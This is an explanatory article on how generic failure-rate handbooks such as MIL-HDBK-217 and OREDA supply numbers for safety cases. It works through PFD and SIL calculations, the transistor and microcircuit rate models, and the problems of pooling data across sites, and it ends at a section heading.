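# Generic failure-rate handbooks as a source of numbers for safety cases

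## What a failure rate is and how a safety argument uses one

A failure-rate handbook is a published collection of figures for how often given kinds of components fail, such as the number of failures per million hours for a capacitor, a gas detector or a shutdown valve. Engineers use one when they must estimate the reliability of equipment that has little or no history of its own. The estimate often goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Handbook figures are generic data, meaning that they come from failures counted on other equipment, usually at many sites or from many makers, and the engineer applies them to an item that was not included in the count.

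### Failure rate, exposure and MTBF

The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time. Estimating it requires both a count of failures and the exposure, which is the total operating time over which they were counted. A list of failures alone is not enough. Suppose that 200 pumps run for 5,000 hours each and three failures occur. The exposure is one million pump-hours, and the estimate is 3 failures per million hours. Exposure is usually measured in hours, but the number of demands may be a better denominator for a device that is mostly on standby, and miles driven may be better for a vehicle.

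A failure rate describes a population of units. The IEEE reference page *Product Reliability* treats reliability as a statistical description of many units, because units differ in how they are made and in the conditions they meet. *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the failure rate at a given age as the fraction of surviving units, per unit of time, that fail in the next instant. NIST compares it to a speedometer reading, which may be different a moment later. NIST reserves the term for parts that are thrown away when they fail, and uses "repair rate" for equipment that goes back into service. Safety engineers say "failure rate" for both, which does little harm while the rate stays constant.

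Plant engineers usually quote failures per million hours. The electronics industry prefers the FIT, which IEEE's *Failure Rate* gives as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, or one failure per billion device hours. A part rated at 100 FIT has a λ of 0.1 per million hours. When λ is constant, its reciprocal is the mean time between failures (MTBF), which is 10 million hours for this part.

An MTBF of ten million hours, or about 1,140 years, describes how often failures occur among many parts over a short time, not how long one part lasts. A company that runs 10,000 of the parts around the clock accumulates 87.6 million device hours a year and should expect about nine failures. Human mortality works the same way. In a rich country, roughly one 30-year-old in a thousand dies in a given year, which amounts to an "MTBF" of a thousand years, but nobody lives that long because the death rate climbs with age.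 The comparison has a historical basis, since NIST traces the methods and vocabulary of reliability to the maritime and life insurers of the nineteenth century.

Equipment also ages, and the standard picture of this is the bathtub curve, a plot of failure rate against age. New units fail at a high but quickly falling rate because of manufacturing defects, a period that NIST puts at several weeks to a few months. A long flat stretch follows, and then the rate rises again as materials wear out. On the flat stretch, the probability that a unit survives to time t is e^(−λt), the exponential model. Under this model, a unit that has run for three years is exactly as likely to fail tomorrow as one that has run for three months. Fries points out in *Hardware Data Analysis* that standards and handbooks that list failure rates and MTBFs assume the item is on the flat stretch. Field data have not always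 supported this assumption, but it makes the arithmetic very easy. The 1,140 years come from extending the flat stretch far past the point where a real part would have worn out.

### From a rate to a number in a safety case

If a control system is filling a storage tank and its control valve sticks open, the tank can overflow. The plant therefore adds a separate safety function, made up of a level transmitter, a logic solver (in effect a small dedicated computer) and a shutdown valve that closes when the level gets too high. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), uses this example to show that a failure rate has to be turned into a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

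The shutdown valve normally stands open. If it seizes in that position, the tank goes on filling and emptying as before, and nobody learns of the fault until somebody tests the valve or the level rises and the valve fails to close. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and for the rest of this example λ is the rate of those failures only. If the valve closes when it should stay open, it interrupts production, but that failure is not counted in λ.

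The safety case needs to know how likely the valve is to be in this hidden failed state when a demand comes. That quantity is the average probability of failure on demand, or PFD. Say that the crew tests the valve at a regular interval τ and repairs it if it has failed. At time t after a good test, the probability that the valve has already seized is 1 − e^(−λt), which for small values is very nearly λt. It climbs in a straight line from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next. The average height of that line is half its final height, so

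PFD ≈ λτ/2.

A failure occurs, on average, halfway between tests, so each failure puts the valve out of action for an average of half a test interval. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore also define PFD as the average fraction of time the function is down.

With λ at 1 per million hours and a yearly test (τ = 8,760 hours), the formula gives 0.0044, or an average of about 38 hours of hidden downtime per valve per year. In any given year, nearly all valves have no downtime, and about one in a hundred is out of action for months.

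IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, sorts PFDs into four bands. It calls them safety integrity levels, or SILs. For functions that see few demands the bands are these:

| Level | PFD | Fails, at most, about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | once in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | once in 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | once in 1,000 demands |
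| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | once in 10,000 demands |

At 0.0044, the valve is within the SIL 2 band, but the claim has to cover the whole function because the valve cannot protect the tank alone. HSE, the British safety regulator, adds the PFDs of the sensor, logic solver and valve, an approximation that works when all of them are small. If the transmitter has the same λ as the valve and the logic solver has a tenth of it, the total is 0.0092, just inside SIL 2. If the control system lets the level run too high once in ten years, the tank should overflow about once in 1,100 years. This overflow rate is the figure that the plant's owner and the regulator care about.

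Everything in the chain is proportional to λ. If the valve rate were 1.2 per million hours instead of 1.0, the total would rise to just over 0.01 and the function would drop to SIL 1, even with the same equipment. Someone who takes the 1.0 from a handbook is therefore relying on it to be accurate to within 20 per cent, at least when the margin is this small.

The formula also has conditions, some of which matter as much as the rate. HSE restricts it to low-demand functions, which the 2001 edition of the standard defines as those with no more than one demand a year and no more than two per test interval. For a function in continuous use, the measure is failures per hour. For functions between the two, IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, permits both measures and gives no guidance on choosing between them, according to NTNU (2025).

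The formula λτ/2 also assumes quick repair. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024) gives the fuller expression for a single channel, (λ_DU + λ_DD) × t_CE, where λ_DU and λ_DD are the rates of undetected and detected dangerous failures and t_CE is the channel's mean downtime after a dangerous failure. This reduces to λτ/2 when undetected failures dominate and repair is quick. Subsea repair is slow. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a safety valve in a subsea well with a λ of 8 per million hours, a test every six months and a month's wait for a repair rig. The time before the failure is detected contributes about 0.0175 to the probability of failure on demand and the wait adds another 0.0058, so leaving out the wait would omit a quarter of the total. The wait counts only if the well keeps producing during it.

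The short formula also assumes that the test finds every fault. Merten (2025), in *Safety*, describes a test's coverage, the share of faults it finds, as a factor that people often misunderstand or overlook. Suppose that the yearly test of the tank's valve catches nine faults in ten, and that the tenth stays hidden until the plant replaces the valve after ten years. The valve's PFD then rises from 0.0044 to 0.0083, even though the handbook's failure rate is unchanged.

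If a second valve is added and either one can stop the flow, the PFD of the pair is (λτ)²/3, or 0.000026, provided the two fail independently. That falls in the SIL 4 band, but few engineers would believe it, because two valves from one maker, in the same pipe and maintained by the same crew, sometimes fail together. The usual correction treats a fraction β of all failures as shared. With β at 10 per cent, the PFD of the pair is 0.00046, about eighteen times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the shared failures. The result now depends on both λ and β, and β is generally a borrowed number too.

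This arithmetic does not cover systematic failures, which come from faults in design, specification or procedure. For example, a valve whose actuator is too weak to close it against full flow will pass every yearly test at low flow but fail whenever it has to close at full flow. IEC 61508 deals with such faults mainly through requirements on how people specify, design and check a system, separately from the PFD calculation.

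### Why designers borrow the rate

The tank's valve does not exist at design time, so engineers cannot estimate λ by observing it. In their review *Expert Elicitation for Reliable System Design*, the management scientists Bedford, Quigley and Walls (2006) observe that engineers can properly assess a system's reliability only once it is in use, but need a forecast well before then to improve the design. They write that the first numbers frequently come from an unstructured search through old records and generic databases for a "ball park" value.

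A single plant may have to wait decades to gather enough failures to estimate a rate. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a plant must wait about 56 years for a single valve with a λ of 2 per million hours to fail a yearly test. A site with 25 such valves would see a failure about every two years. NIST calls it a paradox that a very reliable product fails so seldom that its maker struggles to gather enough failures to demonstrate its reliability. The precision of an estimate depends on the number of failures and hardly at all on the number of units observed, so a test in which 5 of 10 units fail gives a more precise estimate of the rate than one in which 2 of 1,000 do. The three pump failures above, in a million hours of running, give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 9 failures per million hours. A run with no failures would have to last about 3 million hours, or 340 valve-years,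 to show with the same confidence that λ is below 1 per million hours.

Manufacturers can force failures by testing parts at high stress, such as in an oven. They then need a model of how stress speeds up failure to make up for the missing data from normal use, and the result can depend heavily on the model's assumptions. In NIST's worked example, going from 25°C to 125°C speeds up failure by a factor of 133 if the chemical process behind it has an activation energy (its sensitivity to heat) of 0.5 electronvolts, and by a factor of 17,597 if the activation energy is 1.0. An engineer who doesn't know which process will make the part fail therefore learns little from the test about how long it will last at room temperature.

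The engineer therefore uses the failure record of other items as evidence about the new one. Those other items are its reference class. Borrowing their record always assumes that, until the new item has data of its own, it can be treated as one more draw from that class. The items need not be identical, but the engineer must know nothing that marks the new item as better or worse than the rest.

A pooled failure rate can give a SIL that no site in the pool has. Suppose valves fail at 0.2 per million hours at three quarters of the sites, and at 3.4 per million hours at the remaining quarter, where the fluid is dirty. The pooled rate is 1.0, which gives the PFD of 0.0044 and SIL 2. But valves at the clean sites have a PFD of 0.0009, which is SIL 3, and those at the dirty sites have a PFD of 0.015, which is SIL 1. If an engineer cannot tell which kind of site the new tank belongs to, 0.0044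 is the correct average over the two possibilities. An engineer who knows that the fluid is dirty would understate the PFD by a factor of more than three by using that average.

The engineer can narrow the class to valves in dirty service, or further to one maker's valves in dirty service. Each step makes the pool more like the tank's valve but leaves fewer failures to estimate from, until the engineer is back to three events and an interval from 0.6 to 9. I know of no rule for where to stop.

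Bedford and colleagues write reliability as a function of design, production, usage, maintenance and later changes. The common problem with old data is that it comes from equipment that differs slightly from the new equipment in all five. Data collections may also differ in what they count. GlobalSpec's *Reliability, Maintainability and Risk*, a textbook for engineers, notes that some include items replaced during preventive maintenance and others leave them out, which can shift the rate for components with the same description by an order of magnitude.

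Two of the best-known sources produce failure rates in quite different ways. MIL-HDBK-217, the US Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1991), is a set of formulas. The analyst finds the base rate for a type of electronic part and multiplies it by "pi factors" for conditions such as temperature, quality and environment. The handbook came to use the exponential model, with what the US National Academies describe as a generic constant failure rate for each component type. OREDA (Offshore and Onshore Reliability Data) is a pool of failure and maintenance records that oil and gas companies collect from equipment in service. It describes the equipment and its operating conditions and gives a range for the remaining variation in failure rate, whereas MIL-HDBK-217 gives a single figure.

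## How MIL-HDBK-217 calculates a rate for electronics

Histories of MIL-HDBK-217 usually begin with the vacuum tubes in Second World War radios and radars, which failed so often that much of the equipment was out of service at any one time. In 1956 the electronics company RCA issued a report, TR-1100, with formulas for the failure rates of electronic parts, and the first editions of the handbook followed in the 1960s. They gave every monolithic integrated circuit (one built on a single piece of silicon) the same rate of 0.4 failures per million hours, whether it was used in an office or a fighter aircraft.

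Later revisions replaced the single rates with formulas. Revision F, dated 2 December 1991, is the source of all the figures below. In it, the US Department of Defense introduced new models for nine classes of microcircuit and cut the list of operating environments from 27 to 14. Notice 1, of July 1992, corrected minor typographical errors. Notice 2, of 28 February 1995, updated the models for resistors, capacitors, connectors and circuit boards, among other parts. The handbook still has a chapter on vacuum tubes. A receiving triode has a base rate of 5 failures per million hours, nearly 7,000 times the rate of 0.00074 for an ordinary transistor.

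### One transistor in full

The handbook contains two methods. The parts stress method needs a nearly finished design, including the temperature and electrical load of every part. The parts count method is a shortcut for early design, and it is easier to understand after the parts stress method.

For a low-frequency bipolar transistor, the common kind that amplifies or switches signals below 200 MHz, the parts stress formula has a base rate λb and six pi factors:

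λp = λb × πT × πA × πR × πS × πQ × πE

where λp is the part's failure rate in failures per million hours. The US Department of Defense works an example for a dual transistor, which is two transistors in one case, amplifying a signal in a sheltered part of a naval ship. The first of the two has these values:

| Symbol | What it stands for | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| λb | base rate | 0.00074 | one figure for all transistors of this type |
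| πT | temperature | 2.2 | exp[−2114 × (1/(TJ + 273) − 1/298)], with TJ = 62°C |
| πA | application | 1.5 | 1.5 for amplifying, 0.7 for switching |
| πR | power rating | 0.68 | rated power (0.35 watts) to the power 0.37 |
| πS | voltage stress | 0.21 | 0.045 × exp(3.1 × VS), with VS = 0.5 |
| πQ | quality | 2.4 | the military grade called JAN |
| πE | environment | 9 | "naval, sheltered" |

TJ is the temperature of the junction, the active region inside the silicon. It equals the case temperature plus the power the transistor gives off times its thermal resistance. Here the case is at 55°C and the transistor gives off 0.1 watts. Nobody has supplied the thermal resistance, so the analyst uses the handbook's default of 70°C per watt and gets 55 + 70 × 0.1 = 62°C. VS is the applied voltage as a fraction of the rated voltage.

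The rate is then

0.00074 × 2.2 × 1.5 × 0.68 × 0.21 × 2.4 × 9 = 0.0075 failures per million hours,

or 7.5 FIT. The second transistor runs slightly cooler and at 30 per cent of its rated voltage, which brings its rate down to 0.0038. The whole device comes to 0.011.

The base rate is the failure rate of a reference part for which every factor equals 1. That part would be a one-watt transistor of JANTX grade (one above JAN), operating at its full rated voltage in an air-conditioned room, with its junction at 25°C. No real transistor matches it exactly, because πA is either 1.5 or 0.7. The other factors measure how far the actual part is from the reference.

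The expression for πT has the same form as the heat model used in NIST's oven-test example, and the constant 2114 corresponds to an activation energy of about 0.18 electronvolts. Heating this transistor from 25°C to 125°C therefore multiplies its failure rate by 5.9, far less than in that example. The designer has more scope to change the rate through voltage. Running the transistor at 80 per cent of its rated voltage instead of 50 would multiply its rate by 2.5.

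### Changing the grade and the environment

JAN, JANTX and JANTXV are grades in a US military specification for semiconductors, in rising order of quality. A part that meets none of them counts as "lower", and parts in plastic cases have the worst factor of all. With everything else as in the worked example, the grade moves the answer as follows:

| Grade | πQ | Failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
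| JANTXV | 0.7 | 0.0022 |
| JANTX | 1.0 | 0.0031 |
| JAN | 2.4 | 0.0075 |
| Lower | 5.5 | 0.017 |
| Plastic | 8.0 | 0.025 |

The failure rates for the best and worst grades differ by a factor of 11. If a manufacturer sold the same transistor with and without the JAN tests and paperwork, the handbook would give the one without them more than twice the failure rate.

The environment has a much larger effect. With the grade back at JAN and the junction still at 62°C:

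| Environment | πE | Failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Earth orbit | 0.5 | 0.0004 |
| Ground, benign (controlled temperature and humidity) | 1 | 0.0008 |
| Ground, fixed (permanent racks, perhaps in an unheated building) | 6 | 0.0050 |
| Ship, sheltered | 9 | 0.0075 |
| Cargo aircraft, crew area | 13 | 0.011 |
| Missile launch | 32 | 0.027 |
| Fighter, uncrewed bay | 43 | 0.036 |
| Cannon launch | 320 | 0.27 |

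The highest of these rates is 640 times the lowest. Equipment that passes through several environments needs a separate calculation for each. A transistor in a satellite, for example, has a rate 64 times higher during launch than in orbit. The temperature usually changes with the environment. The handbook's default case temperature is 35°C in an air-conditioned room and 75°C in an uncrewed aircraft bay. Raising the example transistor's case temperature from 55°C to 75°C adds about 40 per cent to its rate.

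For this transistor, the choice of environment changes the predicted failure rate far more than temperature does, although a US Department of Defense checklist for reviewers of predictions calls temperature "the biggest driver of part failure rates". πT rises from 1 to about 11 over the whole tabulated range of junction temperatures, from 25°C to 175°C, and the choice of grade can change the rate by roughly the same factor.

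People choose the environment by matching their equipment to a short description. A cabinet at a chemical plant, in a room with cooling but no humidity control, could plausibly count as "ground, benign" or "ground, fixed". Choosing "ground, fixed" instead of "ground, benign" multiplies a transistor's rate by six and the package's share of a microcircuit's rate by four. If this choice raised the λ of the storage tank's logic solver from 0.1 to 0.4 per million hours, the tank's safety function would drop from SIL 2 to SIL 1.

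### Microcircuits

For most chips, the handbook separates the silicon from its package:

λp = (C1 × πT + C2 × πE) × πQ × πL

C1 is a base rate for the die, the piece of silicon itself, and depends on the circuit's complexity. For digital MOS chips, C1 rises in steps from 0.01 for up to 100 logic gates to 0.29 for 30,001 to 60,000 gates, so a chip with hundreds of times more gates has a C1 only 29 times higher. C2 is a base rate for the package and depends on how the package is sealed and how many pins it has. Temperature multiplies only the die term, and the environment multiplies only the package term. In the transistor formula, by contrast, the environment multiplies the entire rate, so moving a part from an office to a ship raises its rate by a factor of nine at any temperature.

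The learning factor πL covers the early life of a product line. It is 0.01 × exp(5.35 − 0.35Y), where Y is how many years manufacturers have produced that type of chip. It falls from about 2 to 1 over the first two years and then stays at 1.

The handbook's first worked example for a chip is a small timing circuit in the crew area of a cargo aircraft. The analyst converts its 1,000 transistors to 250 gates, at four per gate, which gives a C1 of 0.020. The chip gives off 0.075 watts, so its junction is at 50°C, where πT is 0.29. Its ceramic package, with 24 pins and a glass seal, has a C2 of 0.011, and πE is 4. This type of chip has been in production for several years, so πL is 1.

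The quality factor takes more work, because this manufacturer has its own set of tests and doesn't follow one of the standard military classes. Each group of tests earns points, and πQ is 2 + 87/points. Temperature cycling, mechanical acceleration, and electrical, seal and visual checks earn 50 points between them. A "burn-in", in which the maker runs the chips for a time to weed out early failures, earns another 30 together with the electrical tests that follow it. With 80 points, πQ is 3.1. The result is

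(0.020 × 0.29 + 0.011 × 4) × 3.1 × 1 = 0.15 failures per million hours.

The package contributes 0.044 of the 0.050 inside the brackets. A package with a better seal or fewer pins would therefore lower the predicted rate much more than cooling the chip would.

Chips from the strictest military class have a πQ of 0.25, and commercial chips have a πQ of 10. An analyst who can't find out how a chip was screened must also use 10. With commercial screening, the timing chip would have a rate of 0.50. A version from the strictest military class, in an air-conditioned room with its junction still at 50°C, would have a rate of 0.003. The rates for this one small circuit vary by more than a factor of 100, whereas in the 1960s there was a single rate of 0.4.

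### Where the factors come from

The developers of the models fitted them to failure records from the field and from tests, largely by regression. The multiplicative form suits this, because taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln λp = ln λb + ln πT + ln πA + ln πR + ln πS + ln πQ + ln πE

Each record gives an observed failure rate and describes the parts and their use. The regression finds the values of the terms on the right of the equation that best fit all the observed rates together. An exponent such as the 0.37 in the power factor appears to come from such a fit, since no physical theory would predict that particular value.

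The method needs records that include the temperature, voltage, grade and environment as well as the failures. If a record lacks one of these, the developer has to drop it or fill the gap with a typical value. Dropping records shrinks a set of failures that may already be small, while filling gaps adds assumptions that later look like data.

Some values can't be based on much direct observation. The factor of 320 for cannon launch covers guided shells from firing to impact. At 0.27 failures per million hours, the example transistor would fail on average once in 3.7 million hours, or about 220 million one-minute flights. The 320 must therefore have come from another source, probably shock tests or judgement. For lasers, the US Department of Defense reports that it had too few data to model the individual parts, so the handbook gives rates for larger blocks such as the lasing medium.

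The handbook gives no margin of error for any of these figures. The Department describes its models as point estimates, valid for the devices and conditions that the data came from. A reader who looks up 0.00074 for a transistor cannot tell from the table how many failures the figure is based on.

### From parts to a board

The analyst adds up the rates of a circuit board's parts to get the rate of the board. This assumes that the board fails as soon as any part does, so designs with backup parts need a separate reliability model. The table below shows this sum for the semiconductors on a small board in the same naval compartment as the transistor. The timing chip's rate doesn't change, because πE for microcircuits is 4 both in a sheltered compartment on a ship and in the crew area of a cargo aircraft. The second chip, also from the handbook's examples, is a 128-kilobit rewritable memory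 with its junction at 80°C and 10,000 rewrites over its life. The diodes are JAN-grade switching diodes at 60°C and half their rated voltage.

| Part | Number | Rate of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing chip | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Rewritable memory | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Transistor | 10 | 0.0075 | 0.08 |
| Switching diode | 20 | 0.012 | 0.25 |
| All semiconductors | 32 | | 1.37 |

A rate of 1.37 failures per million hours is an MTBF of about 730,000 hours, or 83 years. The complete prediction would give a higher failure rate because it also has to include resistors, capacitors, connectors and the bare board with its solder joints. In its checklist for reviewers, the US Department of Defense notes that many predictions leave some of these out and are therefore too optimistic. The method assumes that only the wire between connectors never fails.

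The memory accounts for about two thirds of the total, mostly because of its wear term. The formula for this kind of memory includes that term because rewriting wears out the storage cells. Here it is 0.38 before it is multiplied by the quality factor of 2. If the software rewrote the memory no more than 100 times, the wear term would fall to 0.003, and the total for the board would fall from 1.37 to 0.62.

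The handbook is well suited to this kind of finding because if every rate on the board were three times too high, the memory would still be the largest contributor and the software change would still halve the total. A safety case, however, depends on the 1.37 figure itself being right.

### The parts count method

Early in a project, nobody knows the junction temperatures or the voltages. The parts count method then uses

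λ = Σ Ni × λgi × πQi

where the sum runs over the types of part. Ni is the number of parts of type i, λgi is a generic rate for that type in the chosen environment, and πQi is the quality factor. The generic rate already includes typical values for temperature, voltage and the other stresses, so the analyst needs only a rough parts list.

Dividing the worked transistor's rate of 0.0075 by its quality factor of 2.4 gives 0.0031. If 0.0031 were the parts count method's generic rate for such transistors on a sheltered ship, ten JAN transistors would contribute 10 × 0.0031 × 2.4 ≈ 0.075, the same as in the board above. In practice the two methods will give different results, because real temperatures and voltages differ from the typical ones. According to the US Department of Defense, the parts count usually gives the higher failure rate, which is the safer error as long as the generic rates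 are not too low.

Neither method produces the λ that a safety case needs. The part models count all permanent failures, including those in which a part only drifts out of tolerance, but the PFD formula uses only the rate of dangerous failures that stay hidden. The analyst has to find out from another source what fraction of failures are of that kind. The rates also apply only to equipment that is switched on and working. The handbook treats each part's rate as constant over time, except for motors.

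### What the handbook is for

In the 1991 text, the US Department of Defense says the handbook provides uniform methods for estimating the "inherent reliability" of military electronics, which it defines as the reliability of a mature design. The handbook is also meant as a common basis for comparing competing designs and a tool for improving them. Suggested uses include finding the parts that contribute most to failure, deciding whether equipment needs cooling, and checking whether a cluster of reported failures is larger than the number of parts would explain. The definition excludes new products with design faults that their makers have not yet found, and safety cases often concern such products.

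In section 3.3 of the handbook, on limitations, the US Department of Defense warns that a prediction "should never be assumed to represent the expected field reliability" as the user measures it, partly because users count different things, such as every removal of a unit for maintenance. Operators, maintenance practices and definitions of failure also vary. Predictions have always come closer to achieved reliability for ground systems than for aircraft, the Department says, because stresses vary more from one aircraft system to the next. It argues that the handbook is still useful as an engineering tool because none of its recommended uses requires the prediction to match field reliability. That is a reasonable argument for using predictions to compare designs, but it does not justify entering them in a safety case as the expected failure rate.

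The same section warns that, in contracts, people who see the prediction only as a number that has to pass a threshold can usually meet the threshold without changing the system. In the tables above, relabelling the ten transistors from JAN to JANTX cuts their rate by more than half, and reclassifying a cabinet from "ground, fixed" to "ground, benign" cuts a transistor's rate to a sixth. The reviewers' checklist includes optimistic quality levels and favourable environments among the assumptions that analysts often make.

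In February 1995 the US Department of Defense went beyond warnings and took away the handbook's contractual force. The chairman of its Defense Standards Improvement Council allowed Notice 2 to be printed only if the cover said, in "big bold black letters", that the handbook is for guidance only and that nobody may cite it as a requirement. According to the Department, a contractor who finds it in a contract as a requirement "does not have to comply". The notice left the handbook's calculation methods in place.

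A standards catalogue lists a further notice from 2022 that validates the handbook. Such a notice normally confirms that a document is still usable without changing its text, so if the entry is right, the models are still those of 1991 to 1995. Their tables cover microprocessors up to 32 bits and memories up to one megabit. A separate model for large chips covers circuit features down to 0.8 micrometres, many times larger than those on a current processor. The Department allows some extrapolation to parts that have evolved gradually from older ones, but calls extending the base rates or their factors beyond the tabulated values "completely invalid".

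## How OREDA turns maintenance records into a rate

In 1981 the Norwegian Petroleum Directorate started the OREDA project to collect reliability data on safety equipment. Offshore installations had no failure data of their own at the time, so analysts borrowed figures from onshore petroleum plants and other industries, according to Wikipedia's *OREDA*, which cites a 1986 conference paper. According to OREDA, a group of oil companies agreed in 1983 to run the project and later extended it to production facilities in general. Clavé (2022), in *Offshore & onshore REliability DAta (OREDA)*, lists seven members, including BP, Equinor, Petrobras and TotalEnergies. OREDA is now a not-for-profit British company whose directors work for its member companies.

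The members collect data in phases of about three years. At the start of each phase, they agree with a project manager on which equipment to cover. Each company then uses its own staff or a contractor to gather and check the records from its installations. The project manager checks the data more thoroughly and removes the contributing company's name before releasing them to the shared database. Members can still see the equipment manufacturers' names.

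### Inventory, failures and maintenance

OREDA collects three kinds of record. An inventory record describes one unit of equipment, including its technical features and operating conditions. A failure record describes one failure of that unit, and a maintenance record describes one repair after a failure or one planned maintenance task.

The inventory provides the exposure, the operating hours used to calculate the rate. Every unit in it has a record, so a unit's hours count even if it never fails. A company's maintenance system may contain nothing about the valves that never needed attention, although those valves account for most of the operating hours. The topside database, which covers equipment above the water, holds more than 20,500 units from 330 installations, with about 40,500 failure records and 85,000 maintenance records, according to Wikipedia. The subsea database holds about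 3,100 units and 3,000 failures.

Companies can pool their counts only if they agree on what a unit is. *Offshore & onshore reliability data (OREDA) collection* (Eisinger and Clavé, 2018), a set of slides by two of the project's managers, sets out a three-level hierarchy. An equipment unit, such as a compressor, divides into subunits, such as power transmission or control, and each subunit divides into maintainable items, such as a casing or a shaft seal. A boundary drawing for each equipment class defines what belongs to the unit. For instance, the coupling between a compressor and its driver is part of the compressor, but a gas turbine used as the driver is a unit of a different class.

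The boundary can have a large effect on the rate. In *Reliability improvement of compressors based on asset fleet reliability data*, Schulze Spüntrup, Londoño and colleagues analysed OREDA's records for 22 offshore centrifugal compressors on eight installations. The most common failure mode was an abnormal instrument reading, which made up more than 30 per cent of all failures. An engineer who took the rate for the whole unit to cover only the casing and rotor would therefore overestimate how often those parts fail.

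### What counts as a failure

OREDA defines a failure as the loss or degradation of an item's ability to perform its function. The definition includes faults that crews find during tests, inspections or planned maintenance, if those faults need repair. It excludes downtime for planned maintenance. It also excludes shutdowns with an outside cause, unless somebody recorded maintenance work on the unit.

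Each failure record has a failure mode, which is the effect that people observed. A valve may fail to close on demand, close when nobody asked it to, or leak. The record also has a severity class:

- A critical failure is an immediate and complete loss of function.
- A degraded failure impairs the function but does not stop it.
- An incipient failure is an imperfection that has no immediate effect.

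A fourth class, "unknown", is for records with too little information to classify the failure. The class depends on how the failure affects the unit itself, regardless of how the surrounding system is arranged. If one of two pumps stops, the failure is critical even if the other takes over at once and production continues as normal.

These classes give the engineer a rate closer to the λ in the PFD formula than MIL-HDBK-217's part models do. For the storage tank's shutdown valve, the engineer would look up critical failures with the mode "fail to close on demand" and leave out cases where a valve closed by itself. That rate still includes some failures that are detected immediately, for example by a control-room alarm, and the engineer has to take those out to get λ.

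OREDA's own collection guideline is an internal document, but much of it is public through ISO 14224, the international standard for collecting reliability and maintenance data in the oil and gas industry. Clavé (2017) writes in *Offshore & Onshore Reliability Data (OREDA) Collection* that the drafters of the first edition, published in 1999, started "more or less" from the OREDA guidelines. Later editions followed in 2006 and 2016. Several of the national representatives who maintain the standard also represent their companies in OREDA, so the two have stayed close. A company that follows ISO 14224 in its own maintenance system can compare its valve data with OREDA's, knowing that both use the same boundaries and definitions.

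### The handbook and the online service

Only members can see the full database. For everyone else, the project has published six handbooks, in 1984, 1992, 1997, 2002, 2009 and 2015. The sixth edition, OREDA (2015), covers data from 2000 to 2009 and has one volume for topside equipment and one for subsea equipment. SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, prepared it with NTNU. According to SINTEF's *OREDA Handbook*, Part I of each volume explains the estimation procedures and Part II contains the data tables.

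The latest printed edition of the handbook is the sixth. A digital handbook came out in 2020, and according to OREDA's *Standards & publications*, an online service called OREDA@Cloud has replaced the printed one, with "new and expanded data". Companies outside the group can subscribe to part of the database. According to Wikipedia, subscribers first got topside data from the phases between 2004 and 2017 and subsea data going back to 2000, then data from the 2018–2020 phase in 2024. The project is now in its fifteenth phase, which ends in December 2026.

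OREDA permits people to use or cite figures from its database only while they have access to it, or after ten years without access. A safety case can stay in use for decades, so an operator that relies on one of these figures may have to keep up its subscription or find another source.

### Reading a data sheet

The handbook has a sheet for each class of equipment and for many narrower groups within a class. Here are the main entries for one failure mode of an invented shutdown valve, with rates per million hours:

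| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Population | about 1,500 valves |
| Installations | 3 |
| Calendar time | 40 million hours |
| Failure mode | fail to close on demand (critical) |
| Number of failures | 55 |
| Lower | 0.04 |
| Mean | 1.66 |
| Upper | 5.45 |
| Standard deviation | 1.89 |
| Failures divided by time | 1.375 |

The population is the number of units that the companies observed. A population of 1,500 valves accumulates 40 million hours in about three years. The sheet also gives operating time, which counts only the hours when a unit was running, and separate failure rates for calendar time and operating time. The two rates can differ greatly for standby equipment. A fire pump that runs for half an hour a week accumulates 8,760 calendar hours a year but only 26 operating hours. If it fails once in ten years, its rate is 11 per million calendar hours and about 3,800 per million operating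 hours. An engineer who mistakenly multiplied the operating rate by the calendar hours in a year would expect about 34 failures a year.

"Lower" and "upper" are the ends of a 90 per cent interval. The standard deviation measures how much the failure rate varies from one installation to another.

The sheet gives two averages, 1.375 and 1.66 failures per million hours. The first is the 55 failures divided by the 40 million hours. The second is what the handbook calls the mean, and it differs from the first because of how the failures were distributed among the three sites.

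### Why adding everything up misleads

Site A had 10 failures in 20 million hours, site B had 40 in 10 million, and site C had 5 in 10 million. The rates are 0.5, 4.0 and 0.5 per million hours.

The simplest way to combine the three sites' data is to treat all the valves as one large sample with one true rate. The best estimate is then 1.375, and 55 failures are enough to give a fairly narrow 90 per cent interval, from 1.08 to 1.72. All three sites' observed rates fall outside that interval, with two less than half its lower limit and one more than twice its upper limit.

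Chance cannot explain differences of this size. If every valve had a rate of 1.375, site B should have had about 14 failures, give or take four, but it had 40. Something about site B is different, perhaps a corrosive fluid, a bad batch of actuators or a less careful maintenance crew. Reliability engineers call such real differences between sites heterogeneity.

Failure rates also commonly differ between individual valves. Lindqvist (2020), in the NTNU lecture slides *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, shows the failure times of 104 closing valves. One valve failed eight times and another seven, together accounting for 15 of the 37 failures, while 88 never failed. If all the valves had the same failure rate, about 73 would be expected to have no failures, and the odds against any valve failing seven or more times would be roughly 100,000 to 1. Lindqvist warns that overlooking such variation may lead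 to wrong predictions for new systems.

Pooling causes two errors here. It weights each site by its hours, so half of the estimate comes from site A simply because site A has more valves. It also produces an interval that reflects only chance. With ten times as many hours and failures at each site, the pooled interval would shrink to between 1.28 and 1.47, but the sites would differ just as much as before. An engineer with a new site would know the average valve's failure rate very precisely but would know no more about which kind of site the new one is.

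The analyst could consider leaving out site B as an exception. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Empirical Bayes Analysis as Implemented in RADS is Described Below* discusses the same problem for failure data from different plants. Leaving out one plant is reasonable when it clearly differs from all the others, but often another outlier appears once the first is gone, and then another. It is simpler to assume that every plant has its own rate and to estimate how widely the rates vary.

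### The multi-sample estimator

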